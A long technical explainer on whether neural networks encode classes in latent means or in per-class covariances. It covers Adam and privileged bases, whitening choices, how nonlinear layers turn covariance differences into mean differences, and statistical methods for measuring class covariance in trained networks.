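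Nonlinear layers weaken this argument, as the earlier ReLU example showed. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that you can still reorder the units in a layer with ReLU, GELU or SiLU without changing what the network computes, and that with ReLU you can also rescale them. The axes therefore matter for the computation, but not necessarily for the classes, since the next linear layer can use any direction.

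A transformer's residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that its axes are not arbitrary in practice, even though the argument for arbitrary axes should apply best there because the layers read and write the stream through linear maps. They provisionally identify the cause as Adam, the usual training algorithm, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's own gradients.

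Adam's steps depend on the choice of axes. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by the same amount, and the gradient determines only whether each weight increases or decreases. For a gradient of (3, 1), the step is proportional to (1, 1). If you rotate the axes by 45 degrees, compute Adam's step there and rotate it back, the step is proportional to (1, 0). Ordinary gradient descent would give a step proportional to (3, 1) either way. The forum post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes the same comparison for a whole training run: if you rotate a network's parameters, train it and undo the rotation, gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

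Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this inside attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare positions in the text. A head's comparisons depend only on the product of two weight matrices, so rotating both matrices together doesn't change the function. Singh trained copies of a transformer that differed only by such rotations. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but separated at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the products differed by 56%. A version of Adam with one shared normalizer for all the weights kept the copies together, which suggests that Adam's separate normalizer for each weight causes the separation.

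Layer normalization, which rescales each latent vector to a standard mean and spread, is another possible source of the special axes. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* finds that it breaks rotational symmetry, while researchers at Anthropic confidently ruled it out as the source. Both findings can be right, because subtracting the average across dimensions singles out only the direction in which every dimension rises equally. It still allows any rotation that keeps that direction fixed, so it doesn't single out the individual axes.

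*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) provides evidence against meaningful axes. McCann reports that separately trained transformers compute the same function in residual streams that differ by an almost uniformly random rotation, and that one fitted rotation is enough to transfer interpretable features between models. If training placed particular features on particular axes, reordering the axes should be enough to match the models. The models were small, with at most about 70 million parameters.

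These results are compatible because an axis can have unusual statistics without a recognizable meaning. Adam could produce a few dimensions with extreme values while most features lie along other directions. The better evidence for meaningful axes still comes from convolutional networks, where random rotations removed most of the units that matched visual concepts. None of this work tested whether networks tend to encode classes as spreads or as correlations along their own axes.

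### Principal components and whitening

Principal component analysis chooses its axes from the total covariance, so it can miss a covariance difference between classes. In the example, the covariances of A and B average to a variance of 1 in every direction. Every pair of perpendicular axes then fits equally well, and in a real sample the choice between them would be random. To find the diagonals, you would have to analyse one class at a time.

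Whitening doesn't determine a unique set of axes either, because any rotation of whitened data is still white. Feucht compares three common choices. PCA whitening rotates the data onto its principal components and rescales them. ZCA whitening does the same, then rotates the data back towards the original axes, which changes the data as little as possible on average. Cholesky whitening builds each new dimension from the corresponding old one and those before it.

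Applied to the example, with the whitening fitted to class A, they give:

| Method | New dimension 1 | New dimension 2 | Class B's variances | Class B's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.53x₁ + 0.53x₂ | 1.58x₁ − 1.58x₂ | 0.11 and 9 | 0 |
| ZCA | 1.49x₁ − 0.75x₂ | 1.49x₂ − 0.75x₁ | 4.56 and 4.56 | −0.98 |
| Cholesky | x₁ | 1.67x₂ − 1.33x₁ | 1 and 8.11 | −0.94 |

All three whitening methods make class A white, but class B differs from it only in spread after PCA whitening, and in both spread and correlation after the other two. A reported difference in correlations between whitened classes may therefore result from the choice of whitening method. This choice also matters when researchers whiten latent vectors to edit them.

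### Choosing axes with concepts or sparsity

Whitened data remain whitened after any rotation, and Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, use this freedom to give each concept its own axis. Their module replaces a normalization layer in an image network. It whitens the pooled latent vectors, then applies a rotation chosen to maximize the average activation of each concept's examples on that concept's axis. In four networks trained to recognize scenes, accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of the original after one more pass through the data.

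The rotation step looks for differences in means. If A and B were the concepts in the example, the average would be zero on every axis, so every rotation would score the same and the method would have nothing to align. (In convolutional layers, Chen and colleagues take local maximums before averaging, so spread could have some influence there.)

They also measured the ratio of the cosine similarity between examples of different concepts to the similarity between examples of the same concept. This ratio averaged 0.94 in a standard network and 0.35 with concept whitening. But centring and whitening change cosines without changing what a linear readout can separate, so the drop doesn't show that the classes became easier to separate. An axis's label also may not describe what the axis encodes. When the concept whitening module was in the second layer, the images highest on the "airplane" axis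 generally had a white or grey object on a blue background.

Sparse autoencoders don't need concept labels. They learn a large set of directions, called features, and describe each latent vector using only a few of them. Rotating the latent vectors doesn't affect how well such a description can work, because the features can rotate too. But stretching the space can matter. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on activations from two language models, with and without PCA whitening.

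| Measure | ReLU, original | ReLU, whitened | Top-K, original | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe using one feature | 75.7% | 81.2% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 81.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Score for removing spurious correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |

To enforce sparsity, ReLU autoencoders penalize the total activation of their features, while Top-K autoencoders keep only a fixed number of features active. Whitening the activations made single features more informative about labels in both types but made reconstruction somewhat worse. The score for removing spurious correlations rose only for ReLU autoencoders, and it was still lower than the score for Top-K autoencoders without whitening. Whether a single feature encodes the class therefore depends partly on how you scale the activations and train the autoencoder.

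### What disentanglement scores measure

A disentangled representation has a separate dimension for each factor of interest, such as an object's colour or class. In *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026) study the case where these factors are correlated. They treat representations as equivalent if an invertible linear change of the latent space turns one into the other. Under different requirements, they then look for the change that best aligns each dimension with its own label.

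Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and contains two labels exactly, and the labels have a correlation of 0.8. These are the best solutions under three requirements:

| Requirement | Correlation with own label | Correlation with other label | Correlation between dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dimensions uncorrelated | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |
| No correlation with the other label | 0.6 | 0 | −0.8 |

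The dimensions align best with their labels when they can be as correlated as the labels are. Making them uncorrelated reduces alignment somewhat, and making each one respond only to its own label reduces it more. Łazęcka and Szczurek prove that this order holds in general, apart from special cases in which alignment does not fall. They found the same order for 20 animal classes in three pretrained image models (CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT).

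Class labels are correlated because an image that belongs to one class doesn't belong to the others. With C equally common classes, the correlation between any two class labels is −1/(C − 1), so it is weak when there are many classes. Alignment here means correlation with a label, so it measures only differences in class means. A dimension whose spread differs between classes but whose mean doesn't has an alignment of zero.

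Disentanglement scores can rank these solutions differently. One score, SAP, is the gap between how well the best and second-best single dimensions predict a label. Using squared correlations, the gap in the example is 0.36 with no requirement, 0.60 with uncorrelated dimensions and 0.36 with exclusive ones. Dividing the gap by the best dimension's own score gives 0.36, 0.75 and 1, so exclusive dimensions now rank first. In the study's simulations, SAP was also higher for uncorrelated dimensions, while two other scores, which measure whether each dimension encodes one label and whether each label uses one dimension, were higher for dimensions that could correlate. All the solutions contain the same information about the labels, so the differences in score come only from the choice of coordinates.

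### Whitening only partly

In *Improving Clinical Interpretability of Linear Neuroimaging Models Through Feature Whitening*, Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026) faced the choice of coordinates for volumes measured from brain scans, rather than for a network's latent vectors. They trained logistic regression, a linear readout, on 280 regional volumes of grey matter and fluid to distinguish people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia from healthy people. Matching regions on the left and right of the brain are strongly correlated, so it is hard to tell from the weights which side matters.

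They whitened the measurements in pairs. For grey matter and fluid in the same region, they removed the pooled correlation completely. For left and right regions, they used a mixture of 30% whitening and 70% no change, to preserve any difference in left-right correlation between patients and healthy people.

Full whitening wouldn't have erased such a difference, since it applies the same invertible transformation to everyone's data. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 in patients and 0.4 in healthy people, with equal means, equal variances and equal numbers of each. Full ZCA whitening changes the correlations to 0.38 and −0.26, which no longer resemble the originals. The 30% version gives 0.70 and 0.20, which are closer to the originals. Logistic regression can't use the difference in either case because it is linear.

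Whitening hardly changed the AUC, as you would expect for a linear readout. The AUC went from 76.4% to 76.2% for bipolar disorder and from 81.7% to 81.0% for schizophrenia. Whitening did change the weights, even though Petiton and colleagues had converted them back to the original measurements. For bipolar disorder, one of the seven largest weights was for a fluid volume before whitening, and five were afterwards.

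The ranking changed because the regression penalized large weights, and whitening changed which combinations of measurements the penalty discouraged. Without the penalty, converting back would have returned exactly the original weights. The new weights for bipolar disorder agreed better with earlier meta-analyses of brain scans, which is some evidence that the whitened coordinates were more useful. For schizophrenia, some important regions moved up the ranking, but the overall correlation with the meta-analyses remained insignificant.

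## How network layers turn covariance differences into mean differences

A network's nonlinear layers can make equal class means different, which no linear change of coordinates can do. If the classes start with equal means, some layer must make the means differ before the final layer, which can only use differences in means.

### Squaring and ReLU

In the example with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, the scaled sum (the two dimensions added together and divided by √2) has a mean of zero in both classes, but a variance of 1.8 in class A and 0.2 in class B. For any quantity z:

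average of z² = variance of z + (mean of z)²

A unit that squares the scaled sum therefore turns the difference in variance into a difference in means, with an average output of 1.8 for class A and 0.2 for class B.

ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has a similar effect. If z is Gaussian with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ:

average of ReLU(z) = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.399σ

The standard deviations are 1.34 and 0.45, so a ReLU unit averages 0.535 for class A and 0.178 for class B.

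A linear readout can use this difference, but its best accuracy depends on which units the layer has. The scaled difference in the table is dimension 1 minus dimension 2, divided by √2.

| Units in the layer | What a linear readout can compute | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One ReLU unit on the scaled sum | The sum, if positive | 62% |
| Two ReLU units, on the scaled sum and its negative | How far the sum is from zero | 74% |
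| Four ReLU units, on the scaled sum, the scaled difference and their negatives | Which of the two is further from zero | 79.5% |
| Two squaring units, on the scaled sum and the scaled difference | The product of the original dimensions | 79.5% |

A single ReLU unit is no more accurate than the best straight line, because a threshold on its output is also a threshold on the sum. Four ReLU units make the same decisions as the best rule. The squaring units also give the correct probabilities, because the difference between their outputs, 2x₁x₂, is proportional to the log-odds, 4.44x₁x₂.

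The weighted sum before the nonlinearity matters as much as the nonlinearity itself. A unit that squares dimension 1 alone averages 1 in both classes. Adding the dimensions first turns the difference in correlation into a difference in variance, which the nonlinearity can then turn into a difference in means. Some nonlinear functions also need a constant added to their input. The S-shaped function tanh, for example, gives opposite outputs for x and −x, so without the constant its average is zero in both classes.

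After squaring, the classes differ in their means and still differ in their covariances. The output of the unit that squares the scaled sum has a variance of 6.48 in class A and 0.08 in class B, so the ratio of the variances has risen from 9 to 81.

### Following each class through the network

*Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* extends this calculation to whole networks. It tracks the mean, covariance and higher-order statistics of each class, rather than individual inputs, from layer to layer.

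Each layer first computes weighted sums, then applies a nonlinear function. With weights W and constants b, the weighted sums change a class's mean μ to Wμ + b and its covariance Σ to WΣWᵀ. Higher-order statistics also change separately at this step, and only the nonlinear function mixes them. For the function z + ½z², which the researchers used in several experiments, the average output is:

average output = μ + ½μ² + ½ × variance

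Layers can also turn mean differences into covariance differences. Suppose a unit's input z is Gaussian with a variance of 1 in both classes, but a mean of 0 in one and 1 in the other. If the unit outputs z + ½z², the output variance is 1.5 in the first class and 4.5 in the second. A covariance difference in a late layer can therefore come from a mean difference in an earlier one.

The paper argues that after the first layer, you can ignore everything except means and covariances. Each unit adds up the outputs of many others, and a sum of many weakly related quantities is close to Gaussian. In a layer with N units, third-order statistics of the sums shrink as 1/√N and fourth-order statistics as 1/N. With 100 units, they shrink by factors of 10 and 100, respectively. This argument assumes independent random weights, but training makes weights depend on each other. The researchers derive conditions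 under which the argument still holds for trained networks, such as weak correlations between units, but they rely mainly on experiments to show that the approximation is good enough.

Squared-error loss gives another reason to focus on class means and covariances. For each class, the average loss is the total variance of the outputs plus the squared distance between their mean and the target. Higher-order statistics can only help if an earlier layer converts them into differences in the mean or variance of the outputs. This doesn't hold for cross-entropy, which depends on the whole distribution of the outputs.

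### How well means and covariances predict a trained network

The researchers tested the reduced description by training its weights on each class's statistics alone and then running an ordinary network with those weights.

On MNIST, ordinary networks with one to four hidden layers of 100 units each reached at least about 94% accuracy. Training them on Gaussian samples with each digit's mean and covariance lowered accuracy on real digits by 2.4 percentage points. Training the reduced description instead lowered it by another 0.9 points. Most of the loss came from simplifying the input, which fits the claim that higher-order statistics matter most in the first layer. The experiment doesn't show how much the covariances contributed, because it didn't include a version trained on means alone.

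On CIFAR-10, the reduced description reached 37.6% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for ordinary training. The researchers suggest that it did better because it used statistics from all 50,000 training images, while ordinary training used 100 images at a time. Both results are poor for CIFAR-10, where convolutional networks exceed 90%. They attribute that advantage to statistics that these small fully connected networks don't extract. The reduced description could therefore be accurate for the small networks but still omit most of what makes convolutional networks more accurate.

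Another experiment shows that whether two classes differ in mean or in covariance can depend on how you describe the input. One class consists of two tight clusters around (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the other of two around (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). If you treat each class as a single Gaussian, the means are equal and the correlations are 0.83 and −0.83. If you describe each cluster separately, all four have the same covariance and differ only in their means.

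The researchers trained small networks with each description, from 100 different random starts, and then switched to another description. All the networks reached at least 91% accuracy before the switch. Switching from class covariances to cluster means made the weights change almost as quickly as at the start of training, so the two descriptions had led to different solutions. When the researchers switched to actual data points, the rate of weight change jumped modestly in networks trained with class covariances but not in those trained with cluster means. This suggests that ordinary training finds solutions more like those based on cluster means.

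### When means and covariances are both equal

In the same paper's example of two mirror-image classes, most of class 1 lies around −0.5 along one dimension and the rest around 1.5. The two classes have equal means and covariances, so the conversion can take more steps. Networks learned to classify these points with about 96% accuracy or more. The reduced description did no better than chance when it used only means and covariances, but including third-order statistics in its first layer brought its accuracy close to the networks'.

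In this example, the first layer applies the function z + ½z² to the informative dimension. Both classes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.8 along that dimension, so both have an average output of 0.4. But the squared term stretches large positive values and compresses moderate negative ones, so the output variance is 1.78 for class 1 and 0.28 for class 2. The second layer can turn this difference in variance into a difference in means.

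The number of layers this takes depends on the nonlinear function. A ReLU unit that subtracts 1 from the same dimension averages 0.125 for class 1 and 0.001 for class 2, so one layer is enough.

### Which statistics networks learn first

These calculations show what a layer can do with given weights. Experiments from 2022 to 2024, mostly with CIFAR-10 or synthetic data, examined which statistics of the input a network uses at different stages of training.

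Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained copies of a ResNet18 on real CIFAR-10 images and on three artificial substitutes, then tested all the copies on real images. For a while, each copy trained on a substitute was as accurate as the one trained on real images.

| Training data | Statistics preserved for each class | Training steps before accuracy diverged |
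|---|---|---|
| Gaussian samples | Mean and covariance | About 50 |
| Images from generative adversarial networks, one per class | Also some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model, labelled by a classifier | Higher-order statistics, more accurately | About 2,000 |

The Gaussian phase was short, since 50 steps of 128 images cover only about an eighth of one pass through the training set, and training lasted 200 passes. Refinetti and colleagues found the same order in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet. However, equal accuracy doesn't prove that two networks use the same information.

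Belrose and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, changed the test data instead of the training data. They drew test examples from maximum-entropy distributions, which are as random as possible given the low-order statistics they must match. If those statistics are the mean and covariance, the distribution is Gaussian. Networks trained on the original data did well on these examples early in training, then got worse. The decline suggests that the networks came to depend on structure the artificial examples lacked. Belrose and colleagues also found that early in training, networks treated images as members of another class when the images' low-order statistics were edited to match that class.

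Refinetti and colleagues analysed a single neuron whose weights first pointed along the difference between the class means, then moved towards Fisher's linear discriminant, and finally changed in response to fourth-order statistics. Fisher's discriminant uses the class means and the average within-class covariance. It doesn't require the covariance to differ between classes, so "learning the covariance" doesn't always mean learning a covariance difference.

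### Why higher-order statistics can be slow to learn

In *Sliding Down the Stairs*, Bardone and Goldt (2024) constructed two classes of 128-dimensional inputs to study the delays. One class is a standard Gaussian. The other has a different mean along one direction, extra variance along another, and a non-Gaussian distribution along a third. The variance along the third direction is adjusted so that the covariance doesn't reveal it.

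A two-layer network learned the mean difference first, then the covariance difference, then the non-Gaussian difference, with long periods of no improvement in between. For a single neuron with d inputs, Bardone and Goldt proved that finding the direction with extra variance takes roughly d log² d examples, while finding the non-Gaussian direction takes roughly d³. With 128 inputs, ignoring constant factors, that is about 3,000 examples compared with 2 million.

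When Bardone and Goldt trained the same network on real images from CIFAR-10, it moved smoothly from Gaussian to non-Gaussian statistics, without such delays. They could reproduce this by correlating the latent variables, the hidden random numbers that determine each example's position along the second and third directions. The network then started using non-Gaussian information after about 10,000 steps, compared with one million or ten million (the paper gives both figures) when the variables were independent.

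Because of the correlation, the covariance carries a little information about the non-Gaussian direction, which helps the network find that direction sooner. For a single neuron, this can reduce the number of examples required to roughly d log² d, though the proof requires a suitable step size and suitable starting weights, which occur in half of random starts. The network's performance on the original data soon diverged from its performance on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance, so it wasn't just learning the more informative covariance.

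The evidence for language models is less direct. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, cites Chang and Bergen (2025), who found that early in training, language models develop a part that predicts each word from the one before it, and Michaelov and colleagues (2025), who found that very early predictions track how common each word is. The progression from simple to complex statistics is similar, but it concerns word frequencies, not the covariance of latent vectors.

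*Position* also questions whether the learning order reflects a preference for simple statistics. Networks might instead learn the most frequent patterns first, and natural data might happen to contain many frequent patterns that simple statistics describe well. The artificial classes provide some evidence that frequency is not the complete explanation, since the number of samples needed there depends on the order of the statistic.

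The order in which a network learns to use mean and covariance differences is separate from how its layers transform them. Early in training, it may use only the mean differences in its input. Later, it can also use covariance differences, which its earlier layers turn into mean differences before the final layer.

### How a layer could find the right directions

A layer can only convert a covariance difference if its weights point in useful directions. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, offer a theory of how training finds them. They study networks whose layers start with very small weights and train one at a time. Early in training, two quantities determine how a layer's weights change:

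mean term = average of (label × z)

second-order term = average of (label × z zᵀ)

Here z is the layer's input vector, and the label is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. If the classes are equally common, the mean term is half the difference between the class means, and the second-order term is half the difference between the classes' uncentred second-moment matrices. If the overall mean is also zero, the class means are opposites, so their outer products are equal and cancel. The second-order term is then half the difference between the class covariances.

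In the two-dimensional example, the mean term is zero. The second-order term is a matrix with 0 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, and its eigenvectors are the directions of the scaled sum and difference. Repeatedly multiplying weights by this matrix makes them grow along those directions, the ones the ReLU and squaring units needed.

Dandi and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. Each layer keeps the directions whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, then applies random weights and a nonlinear function. Repeating this across layers can make complicated structure learnable in stages. In one synthetic task with a numerical target, two stages of second-order learning need on the order of d^2.5 examples, compared with at least d⁴ for a method that can't adapt its features. With d = 100 inputs, that is 100,000 examples compared with at least 100 million, ignoring constants.

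On CIFAR-10 images sorted into animals and vehicles, the algorithm matched or beat gradient descent early in training and with little data, but gradient descent overtook it with more training and data. Dandi and colleagues also trained a network with four hidden layers, one layer at a time. Each layer's main features moved towards the algorithm's directions while that layer was training. The stages were less clear when all the layers were trained together. The theory therefore plausibly explains how layers start to find covariance differences, but it doesn't describe a fully trained network and doesn't yet cover attention, which language models depend on.

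### Where the class is at each layer

The constructed examples show why you can't say where a network encodes the class without naming a layer.

| Difference between the classes in the input | After one nonlinear layer with z + ½z² |
|---|---|
| Correlations only | Means and covariances |
| Means only | Usually means and covariances |
| Third-order statistics only | Covariances, but not yet means |

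The claim that network layers generally shift class information from covariance towards means is therefore only partly right. The shift has to happen somewhere when the input means are equal, as in Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-18, which ended in neural collapse. But class information need not move steadily into the means from one layer to the next, and the covariance differences need not shrink as it does.

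In real image datasets, the class means already differ at the input. The average airplane photograph differs from the average frog photograph, and early in training, networks can classify many images using such differences. In these networks, the layers may mostly strengthen existing mean differences, while adding information from covariances and higher-order statistics.

Most evidence on how the balance between mean and covariance differences changes from the input to the penultimate layer comes from small, fully connected networks. Refinetti and colleagues suggest comparing the internal layers of networks trained on real images with those of networks trained on artificial substitutes for the images. If converting covariance differences into mean differences is important in ordinary image classifiers, it should be possible to identify the layers that do this in networks trained on Gaussian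 samples with equal class means, and to find a similar change in the same layers of networks trained on real images.

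## Measuring per-class covariance in a trained network

Measuring how much class information a layer holds in its covariances takes six steps:

1. Choose a layer and run images through the network that it wasn't trained on.
2. Sort the latent vectors by class and subtract each class's mean from its own vectors.
3. Estimate each class's covariance matrix, and its correlation matrix if you want to ignore differences in spread.
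4. Measure how much the matrices differ between classes.
5. Compare the difference with what chance would produce.
6. Test whether the network's later layers respond to it.

### Collecting the latent vectors

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) groups the penultimate layer's latent vectors by true label and computes statistics for each class. For convolutional networks, it averages each filter's activations over the whole image, which gives one number per filter but loses the information about whether two filters respond in the same place.

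Using only the images that the network classifies correctly would distort the correlations, because any decision rule selects images by where their latent vectors lie. In the example with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, the members of class A that the best rule classifies correctly have a correlation of 0.87, while those it misclassifies have a correlation of −0.52, although both groups come from the same distribution.

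*Artificial Structure Function Search* (2026) maps which units are active together in small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The paper compares the maps by eye and finds that those for correctly and incorrectly classified images differ in every class. This difference is hard to interpret because selecting images by whether they were classified correctly could produce it on its own. The paper also finds a pattern shared by the animal classes, which could be real, but visual inspection doesn't show how much of a map is noise.

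Subtracting the class means matters just as much. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) pool all the classes when they compute correlations between the activations of network components, such as the 224 filters of a CIFAR-10 classifier, so the results include differences between the class means. The paper's interventions don't depend on these correlations, because the researchers picked filters for their class selectivity. Amplifying eight such filters by 30 to 70 times switched the prediction to a chosen class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters.

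### Too many entries for the number of examples

Suppose a layer has 512 dimensions and you have 500 examples of each class. The estimated covariance matrix for each class has 131,328 distinct entries (512 variances and 130,816 covariances). Its rank is at most 499, because subtracting the mean removes one degree of freedom. The estimated variance is therefore zero in at least 13 directions, whatever the true variance is, so the matrix has no inverse.

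If all the true correlations were zero, each estimate would have a standard error of about 0.045. About 6,500 of the 130,816 correlations would still pass a 5% significance test, and the largest would be around 0.2.

The estimated eigenvalues are also too spread out. If the true covariance is the identity matrix, every true eigenvalue is 1. For large matrices, random matrix theory predicts that the estimates range from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², where γ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. When there are more dimensions than examples, some estimates are also exactly zero.

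| Examples per class, with 512 dimensions | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 4.05 |
| 2,048 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 215,000 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

With 500 examples, one direction appears to have four times the average variance, although no direction is special.

Cohen and colleagues treat an estimated covariance as the true one plus noise proportional to √γ, so halving the error in the quadratic rule's log-odds takes four times as many examples. They note that this approximation requires many more examples than the square of the number of dimensions, which here is 512² = 262,144.

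### Shrinkage

Shrinkage reduces the noise by mixing the estimate with a simpler matrix, often a multiple of the identity:

shrunk covariance = (1 − a) × estimated covariance + a × average variance × identity matrix

Setting a = 0.5 changes the range of the eigenvalues from 0–4.05 to 0.5 to about 2.5, so the matrix has an inverse. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage uses the data to estimate the value of a that minimizes the expected squared error. *MM++* (2026), a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, applies this shrinkage to a covariance matrix shared by all classes.

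Shrinkage also pulls correlations towards zero, which can make classes with the same correlation look different. If two classes both have a correlation of 0.4, using *a* = 0.2 for one and *a* = 0.5 for the other gives 0.32 and 0.20. This can easily happen if you choose *a* separately for each class and one class has fewer examples. Using the same number of examples and the same *a* for every class avoids the problem.

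*FeCAM* (Goswami, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of shrinkage. It adds the average variance to every diagonal entry of a class's covariance matrix and the average covariance to every other entry. If all the dimensions have the same variance, this moves each correlation halfway towards the average correlation. With only five examples per class, *FeCAM* adds 100 times as much, so the class's own estimate makes up only about 1% of the result. The matrix then contains almost nothing specific to the class except those two averages.

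### Comparing two covariance matrices

There are several ways to measure the distance between class covariances A and B:

- The Frobenius distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries.
- The Gaussian Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average evidence per example, as defined earlier, with the means set equal.
- The Bures distance is √[trace(A) + trace(B) − 2 trace((A^½ B A^½)^½)]. If the matrices have the same eigenvectors, it depends only on the differences between the standard deviations along them.
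- The angle between leading eigenvectors compares the direction in which each class varies most.

These can disagree completely, even in two dimensions:

| Class A and class B | Frobenius | Divergence of A from B | Bures | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variances of 1, correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 | 2.26 | 3.56 nats | 1.26 | 90° |
| Variances of (1, 0.01) and (1, 0.0001) | 0.01 | 47 nats | 0.09 | 0° |
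| Variances of (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) | 0.014 | 0.00005 nats | 0.007 | 90° |

In the second row, the classes are easy to tell apart because class A varies ten times as much as class B along dimension 2. The Frobenius distance barely reflects this because it doesn't scale differences by the variance in that direction. The Bures distance has the same problem to a lesser degree. The angle depends only on each class's leading eigenvector, and in the third row it is 90° for two nearly identical classes.

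The divergence is the best guide to how well a quadratic readout could separate Gaussian classes. But it depends heavily on the directions with the least variance, which are the hardest to estimate. It also requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is impossible without shrinkage when you have 500 examples and 512 dimensions. The Frobenius and Bures distances don't need an inverse. All these measures ignore the class means and higher-order statistics.

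The distance between two classes' estimated covariance matrices is not zero in a real sample, even when their true covariances are equal. For example, covariance matrices estimated from two sets of 500 examples from the same 512-dimensional standard Gaussian would have a Frobenius distance of about 32. This is larger than the distance from the true covariance, the identity matrix, to a matrix of zeros (22.6).

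You can get a baseline by subtracting the class means, reassigning the examples to classes at random, and measuring the distance again. If the real distance is larger than in 95% of 1,000 such shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation. This tests the whole matrix at once, so it avoids the 6,500 false positives. To test for differences in correlation alone, you can first scale each dimension to unit variance within each class.

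### Reducing the dimensions first

With 50 dimensions instead of 512, a covariance matrix has only 1,275 distinct entries. Researchers often use PCA to reduce the dimensions, but it keeps the directions with the most total variance, which may not be the ones in which the classes differ.

Suppose ten independent dimensions each have a variance of 100 in both classes. Two more each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 in class A and −0.8 in class B. The first ten principal components contain 99.8% of the variance but no information about the class.

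Lartigue and Mukherjee (2022), in *On unsupervised projections and second order signals*, prove that without assumptions about the covariances, PCA has no useful guarantee of preserving a difference between two Gaussian classes with equal means. But when they examined more than 100,000 combinations of covariance matrices, PCA preserved the difference better than random projections did, and it was often competitive with projections that used the class labels. One likely reason is that extra variance in one class along a direction also raises the total variance along it, which makes PCA more likely to keep that direction.

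To compare so many cases, they used the Bhattacharyya distance, which for equal means is:

distance = ½ log( |(A + B)/2| / √(|A| |B|) )

For equally common classes, the best rule's error rate is at most ½ e^(−distance). In the example with correlations of 0.8 and −0.8, the distance is 0.51, so the error rate is at most 30%. The actual rate is 20.5%, so the limit is fairly loose.

Labels can also guide the choice of projection, but Lartigue and Mukherjee found that the theoretically best projection lost its advantage when they had to estimate it from moderately sized samples, because estimating it requires the same high-dimensional covariances.

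For a trained classifier, subtracting the class means before PCA also helps. Otherwise, in a ten-class network close to neural collapse, the first nine components would mostly describe the class means.

### Four controls

Suppose a probe can read the class from a layer. These controls help to show which statistics it uses:

| Control | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each dimension separately within each class, then retrain the probe | Accuracy changes | Correlations affect accuracy, but may be the same in every class |
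| | No change | The distributions of single dimensions are enough |
| Subtract the class means, then retrain a quadratic probe | Lower loss than guessing | The class covariances differ |
| | No better than guessing | They don't differ, or the probe had too little data |
| Replace latent vectors with Gaussian samples that have the same class means and covariances | No change | The probe doesn't need higher-order statistics |
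| | Accuracy falls | It does need them |
| Compare Gaussian classifiers with shared and class-specific covariances | Class-specific is better | Spreads or correlations differ between classes |
| | Shared is as good | Any differences are too small to help or too hard to estimate |

**Shuffling** keeps every marginal but destroys the correlations. The result is easy to misread because correlations affect accuracy even when they are the same in both classes. Shuffling would lower accuracy from 80% to 69% in the earlier example where dimension 2 helped to correct dimension 1, but raise it from 70% to 76% in the version where dogs averaged higher on both dimensions. *Interpretation of Correlated Neural Variability from Models of Feed-Forward and Recurrent Circuits* (2017) derives a similar result for two groups of neurons that prefer different stimuli. Correlations help to distinguish the stimuli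 if they are stronger between the groups than within them, and hurt if they are weaker.

*Graph-Based Representation Learning of Neuronal Dynamics and Behavior* (2024) tests individual correlations in neural recordings by shuffling each channel 1,000 times. It counts a correlation as significant if it falls outside the middle 95% of the correlations from the shuffled data. With 512 dimensions, this rule would still count thousands of chance correlations as significant. It also doesn't test whether a correlation differs between classes.

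Subtracting class means uses the labels, so it can leak label information into the result. Suppose you estimate the means of two classes from 500 examples each, subtract each mean from new examples of its class, and train and test a probe on the results. Each estimate is slightly wrong, and its error shifts every example in the class by the same amount. In 512 dimensions, these errors separate the classes by about 1.4 standard deviations, enough for a linear readout to reach 76% accuracy.

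It is safer to split the data before centring it, and then to centre each part with its own class means. As a check, a linear probe trained with cross-entropy on the centred data should do no better than guessing. If you centre the whole dataset by class and then split it in half, the remaining differences between class means are equal and opposite in the two halves, so a linear probe trained on one half can score below chance on the other.

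Even without leakage, a quadratic probe could miss a real difference, because it has 131,328 weights for squares and products and two classes provide only 1,000 examples. You can measure how large a difference the procedure can detect by running it on data where the difference is known, such as the four classes with identical marginals in *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination*.

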